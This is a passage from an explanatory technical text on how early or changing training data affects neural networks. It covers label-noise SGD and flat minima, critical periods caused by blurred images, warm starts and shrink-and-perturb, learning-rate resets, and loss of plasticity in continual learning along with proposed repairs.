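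u − ηrv and v − ηru.

Squaring both and subtracting shows that the step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r².

At u = 2 and v = 0.5 the network fits the example, so r = 0 and the weights don't change. If the target then switches at random between 0.5 and 1.5, the error is about 0.5 in one direction or the other, even when uv = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, u² − v² shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average. It starts at 3.75 and should be below about 0.03 after 2,000 steps, with both weights staying near 1. The noise has this consistent effect, even though it averages to zero, because the shrinkage depends on the square of the error.

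The start and end of this path differ in curvature. On the curve uv = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². The second is 4.25 at the start and 2 at u = v = 1, its lowest value on the curve. A minimum is called sharp if its eigenvalues are large, because the loss rises steeply around it, and flat if they are small.

Damian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, if training starts near a global minimum, SGD with label noise reaches a point close to where the gradient of

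L + λR

is nearly zero. L is the ordinary training loss and R is a penalty on sharpness, which for small learning rates is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Its strength is λ = ησ²/B, where σ measures the label noise and B is the batch size. Momentum of 0.9 makes λ ten times as large, and networks with momentum did better in their experiments.

### Whether flatness is the reason

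In those experiments, a smaller sum of the eigenvalues correlated strongly with higher test accuracy. But the correlation doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement. The two-weight network computes exactly the same function at its sharp and flat minima, so it performs equally well at both on every new input. In larger networks, moving towards a flatter minimum can also change their predictions on new images, and flatness may accompany the useful change without causing it.

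Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, analyse a model they can solve exactly. In this model, SGD is biased towards small fluctuations in the gradient, and towards flat minima only when the label noise is equally strong across all outputs. If the noise is uneven, training can end at an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, explain the benefit of label noise with less reliance on flatness. Large networks can often fit their training data while their weights hardly change, a condition called the lazy regime. In the paper's two-layer linear networks, label noise makes the output layer oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer until the network leaves this regime. Its units then align with the true solution. Label noise also raised ResNet-18's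 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points from an ordinary start, so the benefit isn't limited to damaged networks.

### When random labels help

Training on random labels first can also speed up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. In one setup, the second stage was faster than training from scratch. It was slower than training from scratch when they changed the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes. Faster training was much more common across their wider set of experiments.

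Maennel and colleagues attribute the gain to the early layers. Even when the labels are random, the images have patterns of their own, such as neighbouring pixels that tend to vary together. The researchers prove, for idealised inputs, that the first layer's weights line up with the main directions in which the data varies. In a small network, replacing the learned filters with randomly drawn ones that had the same statistics reproduced almost the whole gain, so the network didn't need the particular weights it had learned.

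The harm came from the later layers. When the task changed, many of their ReLU units stopped activating, sometimes permanently, which left less capacity for the new task. Making the layers wider reduced this problem.

These results don't contradict the 28.8-point gap, because faster training doesn't imply a better final network. With real labels, test accuracy ended up lower after random-label training in both VGG16 setups, including the one that trained faster. Maennel and colleagues also used different images in the second stage and restored the weights to their original size before it began, so their networks started that stage without memorised answers for those images or enlarged weights.

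*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the internal activity of most networks trained on completely random labels could still be used to build a classifier with significant accuracy on test images, if the true training labels were available. This shows that the networks preserved useful information about the images, but not that training on random labels created that information.

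*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that training briefly on a small, randomly labelled data set first sped up later learning of parity and other synthetic tasks. In a two-layer network, the first layer's gradient is proportional to the output weights, which start very small. Chance patterns in a small data set make the output weights grow quickly, so the first layer learns faster once training switches to the true labels. Choosing suitable starting scales or learning rates for each layer gave much of the same benefit without random labels.

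The parity task also has no bad global minimum like the one ResNet18 reached. With 20 binary inputs there are only about a million possible examples, and the large training set contained all of them, so a network that fits every training example is right on every possible input.

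## Training on blurred images or a small subset first

The networks in the previous section first memorised random labels. Early training can also do lasting harm when the labels are correct, if the first images are blurred or too few.

### Blur in the first epochs

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life during which poor sensory input causes permanent impairment. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, for example, the loss of sharp vision in that eye depends on how long the covering stays on. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar pattern in image classifiers.

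They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail but keeps the overall shapes and colours. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on the original images for another 160, and measured its final test accuracy. If the blurred phase lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than one trained only on the original images, with up to three times the error rate.

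In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points in training. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while test accuracy was still rising quickly. Blur that began much later had little or no effect.

Other kinds of bad early data did less damage. Networks recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or with permuted class labels. Permuting the labels gives every cat the same wrong label and every dog another, so the images are still grouped correctly and the last layer only has to relearn which label goes with each group. Replacing each image with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because the network learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail.

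The first layer's filters support this explanation. Networks trained on clean images developed filters that respond to fine detail, while those trained on blurred images developed only smooth ones. If training on blurred images went on too long, the filters stayed smooth even after 160 epochs on clean images.

### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain critical periods using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the network's output probabilities. For a single weight w, it is the average of

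(slope of log p(y | x) with respect to w)²

where x is a training image, y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions, and p(y | x) is the probability the network gives that label. Adding up this quantity over all the weights gives a single number for the network.

In a network trained on clean images, this number rose steeply in the early epochs and then fell while test accuracy was still slowly improving. It peaked around the epochs when blur did the most harm. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network first forms strong connections quickly and later prunes them, after which it can no longer rearrange them easily. Their measurements for separate layers fit this account. Clean training concentrated the information in the middle layers, while 100 epochs of blur concentrated it in the higher layers, where it stayed after the blur ended. When the blur ended earlier,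 some of the information moved back to the middle layers.

The rise and fall could also have a simpler cause. Suppose the two-weight network from the previous section, with output uvx, uses the logistic function to convert its output into a probability p. At x = 1 the total Fisher information is p(1 − p)(u² + v²), which is 0.005 when both weights are 0.1, 0.39 when they are 1, and 0.002 when they are 3. It rises at first because larger weights make the output more sensitive to weight changes, and it falls later because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change when the weights do. A fall in Fisher information therefore doesn't show by itself that a network has become harder to rearrange.

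Achille and colleagues doubt that blur pushes the network towards a bad minimum. If it did, they argue, the network would either end up there or escape completely, but the measured accuracy declined smoothly as the blurred phase got longer. This is a good argument against a single bad minimum, but a large network has many minima that fit the training data and differ in test accuracy. A longer blurred phase could lead to gradually worse ones, as extra mislabelled copies did in the random-label experiments.

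### Critical periods in linear networks

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reproduced the effect in networks with no activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so it can only compute linear functions, but with several layers its training is still nonlinear.

Their task was to fill in a 100 by 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. This is possible when the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. The product of the network's matrices was trained to match the known entries, and the error over the whole table measured how well the network generalised. The networks trained first on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5, for 30,000 epochs.

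Networks with two or three layers did worse on the second table if they had first trained long enough on the first, and the effect was larger with three layers than with two. Single-layer networks showed no effect, but this is a weak comparison because they never update the unknown entries, so they get them wrong with or without the earlier training.

The paper's equations suggest why depth matters. Any table can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ. In a network with D layers, a pattern's strength changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/D). With three layers, a pattern of strength 0.01 changes about 460 times more slowly than one of strength 1 under the same gradient. A network that starts with small weights therefore builds up a few patterns at a time and can fit the known entries before it has used many. A network that has already learned ten strong patterns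 can adjust all of them to fit the new entries, which gives a higher-rank solution that is wrong elsewhere. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries the effect disappeared, because the data then left much less room for wrong solutions.

These networks had no ReLU units that could die, and they were trained at a constant learning rate. A critical period can therefore occur without dead units or a falling learning rate, though either could still contribute to one in an ordinary network. Kleinman and colleagues also used all the known entries at every step, so the network had no minibatch noise to help it forget its first task.

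### Warm starts

A warm start means starting training from an earlier model's weights instead of random ones. This can appeal to a company that receives new data every day and doesn't want to retrain from scratch each time. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can make the final network less accurate.

They trained networks on a random half of the training data until convergence, then on all of it. The table compares these networks' accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images with that of networks trained on all the data from a random start.

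| Network and optimiser | Random start | Warm start | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% | 3.6 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% | 1.6 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% | 3.3 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% | 0.5 |

The first half of the data had nothing wrong with it, and the warm-started networks fitted the training data about as well as the others. But they reached solutions that generalise less well, as the networks in the random-label experiments did. Warm-starting did much less harm to logistic regression, whose convex loss has no separate basins.

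A few epochs on half the data were enough to harm the network's performance, so stopping the first phase early didn't help. The gap was smaller when the first phase used a larger share of the data. When new images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network continued from its previous weights, the gap grew with each round.

L2 regularisation didn't close the gap either. At the strongest setting, it raised the accuracy of randomly initialised networks to 72.7%, but that of warm-started ones to only 63.9%. L2 worked much better in the random-label experiments, perhaps because those started with a learning rate of 0.1, while Ash and Adams used 0.001 throughout training. Ash and Adams also tried rates of 0.01 and 0.1 and smaller batches, and some warm-started networks then matched those trained from scratch. But these networks took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation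 with their starting weights, so they had retained little of the first phase's training.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy that keeps much of what the network has learned:

1. Train the network on the data available so far.
2. When new data arrives, multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1.
3. Add a little random noise, taken from a freshly initialised network whose weights have been scaled down.
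4. Train on the old and new data together.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

w ← λw + noise.

With λ = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and with λ = 0 only the random weights are left. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch and was much faster. Some smaller values gave better accuracy than retraining and were still faster. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) applied the method to training on a fixed data set and used λ = 0.4 for all its networks.

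Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without necessarily changing its answers. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by a positive factor λ multiplies every output score by λ^L, so the highest score stays the highest. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the scores fall to 0.216 of their original size.

This changes how strongly old and new images affect training. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a score 5 higher than the wrong class on an old image, but 2 lower on a new one. The size of the loss's slope with respect to this difference is one minus the probability of the right class, which is 0.007 for the old image and 0.88 for the new one. The new image therefore has about 130 times as much influence. After shrinking, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.61, so the new image has only 2.4 times as much influence.

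Ash and Adams measured a large imbalance of this kind in warm-started ResNets and found that shrink and perturb reduced it, which they think is why the method works. Adding noise without shrinking the weights raised accuracy to 54.4%, close to the 55.2% of a random start, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34. Shrinking only the last layer didn't work.

Shrinking the weights also makes each training step larger relative to them. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative step size the effective learning rate. In a network whose normalisation cancels changes in the scale of the weights, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the squared size of the weights for gradient descent, or by their size for Adam. Setting λ = 0.6 therefore multiplies it by about 2.8 for gradient descent and 1.7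 for Adam. Part of the benefit of shrink and perturb may come from these larger steps, which make it easier to leave the current basin.

### Resetting the learning rate

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) argues that simple changes to the learning rate can avoid most of the harm from blur and warm starts. Pawlak repeated Achille and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-18, then replaced the blurred phase with a warm start on 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the training set. Both kinds of early training lowered the final accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value at the start of the clean phase restored all of the lost accuracy for the warm start and almost all of it for blur.

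The original schedule explains why this could matter so much. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by 0.97 after every epoch, including the blurred ones. After 100 epochs of blur it is 0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0048, so the clean phase begins at about one twentieth of the learning rate a fresh network would start with. The last column of the table uses Das and colleagues' measure of how much of its starting point a network forgets. This measure depends on the sum of the squared learning rates.

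| Blurred epochs | Learning rate when clean training starts | Compared with a fresh network | Forgetting over 160 clean epochs, compared with a fresh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.054 | 54% | 30% |
| 40 | 0.030 | 30% | 9% |
| 60 | 0.016 | 16% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 0.0014 | 1.4% | 0.02% |

The damaged network and the control both train on clean images for 160 epochs, but the damaged network does so at a much lower learning rate. The performance gap between them therefore combines the effect of the blur with the effect of the lower rate. The lower rate also weakens L2 regularisation, which shrinks the weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate.

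The learning rate schedule may also help explain why 40 epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30. When the blur ends, the learning rate is still at 30% of its initial value if the blur started at the beginning of training, but only 12% if it started at epoch 30. Blur that starts very late can't move the weights far, because the steps are already small.

Pawlak also tried restarting at other learning rates, and higher rates consistently led to better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 widened the gap when the blur ended at epoch 20 or 40, because the ordinary schedule would have used a higher rate at those epochs.

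### How much of the harm is permanent

Achille and colleagues had already ruled out a falling learning rate as the explanation, because they found a critical period even with a constant rate, though it lasted longer. However, the constant rate they used on CIFAR-10 was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate for that network. Their result shows that a critical period can occur without a falling rate, but the steps may still have been too small for the network to recover. A constant rate of 0.05 would have been a better test.

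Other work supports Pawlak's result for warm starts. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second phase closed much of the gap, and suggested that the rest remained because a constant high rate prevents the network from settling. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. Raising the learning rate again for the second phase and then lowering it closed the gap. The full benefit also required stopping the weights from growing during the first phase, since larger weights reduce the effective learning rate.

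In these experiments, a higher learning rate lets networks escape that were trapped under the original schedule, and this seems to reverse the harm from warm starts and most of the harm from blur. Pawlak's evidence is limited because it comes from a short, single-author study of one type of network on CIFAR-10. The study also doesn't show whether a still higher rate or longer training would close the small remaining gap for blur. A network that recovers by forgetting its early training may need as much further training as a new one, as Ash and Adams found.

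Early data can also slow later learning without preventing it. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the more imbalanced the classes in a digit classifier's early data, the longer the classifier later took to learn the rare classes.

### Which corruptions do most harm

Pawlak compared 17 kinds of image corruption, taken from the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark described earlier, without resetting the learning rate. At severity five, the highest standard level, they fell into three groups:

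| Lasting loss of accuracy | Corruptions in the early phase |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Less than 2 points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost and snow; impulse noise |
| More than 2 points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, glass blur, Gaussian and speckle noise |

Pawlak concludes that corruptions do the most harm when they disturb the fine structure of an image and the least when they only change its colour or brightness. At a constant learning rate, the mild corruptions helped slightly, perhaps because they acted as data augmentation.

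Among pixelation, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, noise did the most harm at severity five but the least at severity nine, a level Pawlak added to the standard scale. This fits the finding that pure noise does less damage than blur, since very noisy images contain little that the network could learn wrongly. Training on only 2% of the images did more harm than any of these corruptions.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. If one class in ten loses 10 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose none, the average falls by only one point. Pawlak corrupted the images of one, two or five classes during the early phase of training, then trained on clean images of every class. The final networks often confused the previously corrupted classes with the always-clean ones, but confused the always-clean classes with one another no more than usual.

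A likely explanation is that the corruption itself revealed part of the label. If only five classes are blurred, the network can use the blur to identify which half of the classes an image belongs to, so training does little to make it learn other differences between the two halves. Pawlak suggests that resetting the learning rate helps less with this kind of damage, but the published comparison of class errors doesn't test that.

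### Training on corrupted images throughout

Networks can learn to classify clean images by training on badly corrupted ones alone. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced a random share of the pixels in every training image with noise but kept the labels correct. They used MNIST and two similar data sets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. With 80% of the pixels replaced, small fully connected networks still classified about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly on all three data sets, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

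This happens because noise averages out over many images. Suppose a pixel is 0.5 brighter on average in one class than in another. Replacing 90% of the pixels shrinks the difference to 0.05. The noise in a single image is much larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, but averaging over 6,000 images reduces it to about 0.004.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive the rule that very wide networks learn when the noise is very heavy. The network compares a test image with the average clean image of each class, measured relative to the average of all the images, and chooses the best match. Networks of ordinary size followed this rule closely once about 90% of the pixels were noise.

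This doesn't contradict the critical-period experiments, which measured how far networks fell short of ones trained only on clean images. Networks trained on noisy images also did worse on clean test images than networks trained on clean ones. The method depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel and from image to image. Blur removes the same kind of detail from every image, so averaging more blurred images can't bring it back. MNIST digits are also simple enough for a class average to be a useful template. An average is much less likely to be useful for photographs of animals and vehicles in different positions.

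## Training on a long sequence of changing tasks

A warm start gives a network new data once, but a network that has to keep learning, such as one that steers a robot over changing ground, receives new data repeatedly. The harm can build up until the network learns little better than a linear model, even if all the data is clean and correctly labelled.

A network has lost plasticity when it no longer learns new tasks as well as a freshly initialised one would. This differs from forgetting, in which the network gets worse at old tasks but may still learn new ones well.

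### Two thousand pairs of ImageNet classes

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. A network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and then moves on to another pair. The 1,000 classes allow about half a million pairs. Each task has 1,200 training images and 200 test images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the network trains on it for 250 epochs. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a lasting fall in test accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

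The network had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones and trained by SGD with momentum. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was near or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%, which means the error rate roughly doubled. The network was still learning something, since guessing would score 50%.

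The linear network is a stable baseline because its accuracy can't decline over the sequence. The researchers reset the output layer at the start of each task, and a linear network has no other layers, so it starts from scratch every time. The deep network also got a new output layer for each task, so its decline must have come from the hidden layers. By the end, these were little more useful to the output layer than the raw pixels would have been.

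### Other tasks, other networks

Resetting the learning rate repaired a single warm start in Pawlak's experiment, but it wasn't enough when Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, starting with five classes and adding five more at a time. They reset the learning rate to 0.1 at each addition and also used momentum, L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and data augmentation. Up to 40 classes, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

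They also tested much smaller networks on MNIST. Each task shuffled the pixels of all the images in one fixed way, and the network saw each of the 60,000 images once before the next shuffle. Over 800 tasks, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. The fall was steepest in networks with 100 units per layer, but accuracy also fell somewhat in those with 10,000 over the 150 tasks they trained on.

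Dead units can't be the whole explanation. Dohare and colleagues tried six activation functions on a regression problem whose inputs changed slowly, including leaky ReLU, which always passes some gradient. The error eventually rose with all six, although much less with some than others.

In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions, performance can collapse even when the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on a floor of constant friction using PPO, a standard algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. The robot's behaviour determines what data it receives, so the data shifts whenever the behaviour does. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network both forgetting how to walk and being unable to learn it again.

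Adam, the optimiser that PPO normally uses, causes part of the problem. It sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the second average adapts much more slowly than the first. If a weight's gradient suddenly becomes 100 times its usual size, the next step is about 3.3 times its usual length. With both rates at 0.99, it would be only 0.2 times its usual length. Equal rates made the robot's decline less severe but didn't prevent it.

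### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep replacing the units that contribute least. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds these steps to each ordinary training update:

1. Add one to the age of every hidden unit.
2. Update each unit's utility, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · (|v₁| + … + |vₙ|), where h is the unit's output and v₁ to vₙ are its outgoing weights.
3. Count the units older than a set age, multiply by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total for the layer.
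4. When the total exceeds one, pick the old unit with the lowest utility, give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. Then subtract one from the total.

With a replacement rate of 0.00001 and a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 200 updates. A dead unit's utility shrinks by 1% per update because the unit adds nothing to it, so the unit soon becomes a candidate for replacement.

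A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it initially has no effect on the network's output, and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. But the outgoing weights receive a gradient whenever the unit is active, and once they change, the incoming weights can learn too. The age limit prevents the unit from being replaced again during this period because of its low utility.

This method did best on the ImageNet pairs, with no sign of decline over 5,000 tasks, and it closed the gap on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task it needed about 10 epochs to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 125 for a fully reinitialised network. So the network kept its ability to learn and also used what it had learned on earlier tasks.

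### Why gradient descent can't undo the damage

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that gradient descent can't leave two kinds of damaged state. In one, units are frozen, meaning their activation functions are flat at every sum they receive, so no gradient reaches their incoming weights. Dead ReLU units are frozen, and tanh units with very large weights effectively are too. The proof assumes the units stay saturated on all the inputs they receive, but a new task may change those inputs enough to revive some units.

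In the other damaged state, units are duplicates of each other but still receive gradients. For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two ReLU units, two outputs and no biases has to copy its input, so that (1, 0) gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0, 1). The loss is the sum of squared errors. All eight weights start at 0.4, so the two units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights.

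Each unit outputs 0.4 on either example, so both outputs of the network are 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. That is 0.68 too low where the target is 1 and 0.32 too high where it is 0. The gradient for every one of the eight weights is

2 × 0.4 × (−0.68 + 0.32) = −0.288.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights all move to 0.4288. The units are still identical, so they receive the same updates at every later step. The weights settle at 0.5, where the network outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both examples and the loss is 1. Two identical units can do no better, because together they act as a single unit. If they differed, one could copy the first input and the other the second, which would bring the loss to zero.

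The all-zero network in the first section had the same problem. Joudaki and colleagues' theorem is more general, because it covers groups of duplicated units and requires only certain sums of their weights to match, not the weights themselves. It holds for any data, so a new task doesn't help. It also holds for momentum and Adam if their running averages start equal. Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, as a possible exception. But it wouldn't separate the two units above, because it shrinks equal weights equally.

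### What noise and dropout change

The two-unit network has stopped at a saddle point. Adding 0.01 to four of the weights and subtracting it from the other four can make one unit connect slightly more strongly to the first input and output, and the other unit to the second. For a shift of size δ in this direction, the loss is (1 − 4δ²)², which falls all the way from 1 at δ = 0 to zero at δ = 0.5. With the same learning rate, the shift initially grows by about a fifth per step, and the loss is below 0.001 after 30 steps.

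Joudaki and colleagues saw similar escapes in larger networks. They trained a network, built a wider one with duplicated units that had the same activity, and continued training. Under SGD and Adam, the duplicates' activity stayed the same. In simple fully connected networks, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient made their activity start to differ. Vision transformers also left the duplicated state after a small disturbance, but they didn't move far from it.

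Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, can separate duplicate units because it often updates one without the other. It is less reliable when the damage arises naturally. Its effect was mixed or harmful in Joudaki and colleagues' tests on a changing regression task, and it worsened the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' MNIST tests.

On that regression task, Joudaki and colleagues trained with plain SGD for the first half of 5 million examples, and the error rose. They then switched to continual backpropagation, and the error fell. The network was therefore trapped under SGD but could escape with continual backpropagation. They leave open whether a network rescued this way can find solutions as good as those found by a newly initialized network.

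It is also less certain why ordinary training leads to these states. Joudaki and colleagues argue that late in training a network compresses its features into a few directions, which helps it generalise on the current task but produces duplicated units. In their tests on 40 successive tasks, dead or duplicated units became more common as training accuracy fell. This is consistent with their argument but doesn't show which change caused the other.

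### Warning signs

Researchers would like to detect the problem before accuracy falls, and they mostly measure four things.

The simplest measure is the share of dormant units. A unit's activity score is its average absolute output divided by the average for its layer. Units that score below some threshold, such as 0.01, count as dormant. The measure includes both dead and nearly dead units.

Effective rank estimates how many different features a layer provides. Record the layer's outputs on a sample of examples in a table, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. The table's singular values measure the size of the outputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

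exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

The effective rank is 10 when ten directions have equal shares of the total. If one direction has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.6, so most of the units add very little.

When the average size of the weights grows, the effective learning rate can fall, which *SingularClip* (2026) lists among the mechanisms behind loss of plasticity.

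Curvature can hinder training in two ways. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian may grow so large that steps overshoot, or so many eigenvalues may shrink towards zero that few directions of useful curvature remain. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites strong evidence that loss of plasticity coincides with a drop in the rank of part of the Hessian.

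None of these measures predicts the failure reliably. The table gives Dohare and colleagues' results on the shuffled MNIST tasks, compared with plain SGD.

| Method | Loss of plasticity | Dead units | Weight size | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Less | Keep increasing | Stops growing | Lower |
| Shrink and perturb | Almost none | Fewer | Stops growing | Lower |
| Dropout | More | Similar | Similar | Similar |
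| Adam | Much more | About 60% | Similar | Drops early |
| Continual backpropagation | None | Almost none | Stops growing | Stays high |

Effective rank would have wrongly indicated a problem with shrink and perturb, and no measure in the table explains why dropout failed. Weight size distinguished the three methods that helped from the others, but it did not reflect how much worse Adam was than plain SGD.

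Results also vary between tasks. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), effective rank ordered the methods correctly on the ImageNet pairs, but on CIFAR-100 it no longer agreed with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites counterexamples for dormant units, rank and weight size, and work showing that Hessian rank isn't sufficient by itself either. Measuring the recovery gap directly on a new task is still the safest test.

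### Repairs and their costs

A full reset restores plasticity by definition, but the network has to relearn everything. That may be acceptable for an image classifier whose old data is still available, but much less so for a robot in use. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids the sudden drop in performance by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the acting network's recorded experience. At fixed intervals, the acting network is reset and the two swap roles. On simulated control tasks, this method scored about 12% higher over the course of training than ordinary resets and 38% higher than no resets. It requires training a second network, though two half-sized networks did nearly as well.

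Resetting single units is less drastic, but evidence that it works is mixed outside Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *FIRE* that continual backpropagation and two similar methods did poorly on image tasks where the training data grew over time, possibly because the methods target a network's ability to fit new data, while these tests measured accuracy on unseen images.

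Ordinary L2 regularisation adds almost no computation, and it prevented the decline on the ImageNet pairs. On the shuffled digits, it only partly prevented the decline, and only for a narrow range of strengths. The walking robot needed such strong regularisation that it got stuck with a mediocre gait. L2 also can't be relied on to revive a dead unit, because if it shrinks the unit's weights and bias by the same factor, a negative sum of weighted inputs and bias stays negative.

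A variant adds λ‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights towards their initial values w₀ instead of towards zero. This should work on both dead and duplicate units, because a dead unit moves back towards weights at which it was probably active, and duplicates move towards different starting points. It requires storing a copy of the initial weights. Han and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned more slowly, since the pull continues throughout training and interferes with fitting the task.

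Normalisation layers, which rescale the sums that units receive, are already common and add little computation. Joudaki and colleagues found that they generally kept effective rank higher and dead units rarer, but couldn't separate duplicate units that had already formed. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* cites a study in which layer normalisation combined with L2 was highly effective. In Dohare and colleagues' MNIST test, however, a form of normalisation designed for single examples helped at first but later led to worse performance than plain SGD. Their CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity despite having both batch normalisation and L2.

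FIRE, Han and colleagues' method, acts only when new data arrives. It replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

This leaves the matrix's directions alone and sets its singular values to 1, so that no direction dominates. Computing it exactly would be slow, so FIRE divides W by its overall size to get X, then repeats

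X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX).

Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 0.3, the division gives 0.995 and 0.0995. Five repetitions then bring them to about 1 and 0.66, reducing their ratio from 10 to about 1.5. A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero, so FIRE can't separate perfect duplicates, though it enlarges small differences between near-duplicates.

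Five repetitions were enough in practice and added less than 1% to training time. After a warm start on 10% of the data, FIRE beat every alternative on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer, the competing method DASH did better. Shrink and perturb usually did worse than FIRE, even though it was carefully tuned in some of the tests. All the image and language experiments kept the old data available, so they don't show how much FIRE would make a network forget if that data were unavailable.

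### Gradual and abrupt change

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abruptness itself does harm. Each of their MNIST tasks gave every image a new random label, which a small network had to memorise. With abrupt switches, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks.

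They then made the change gradual. The target for each image shifted from its old label to equal probabilities for all ten classes, and then to the new label. A step of 0.5 gives one stage between the old and new labels, and a step of 0.02 gives 49. In this comparison, abrupt change caused a large drop in accuracy after about 20 tasks. A step of 0.5 reduced the harm, and a step of 0.02 kept accuracy almost perfect.

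Besides smoothing the change between tasks, fading the labels may act as a partial reset. Halfway through, the best answer to every image is the same, so the network has to unlearn its memorised labels before it learns new ones. But Liu and Mou also got good results, particularly on text, by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task, which involves no such midpoint.

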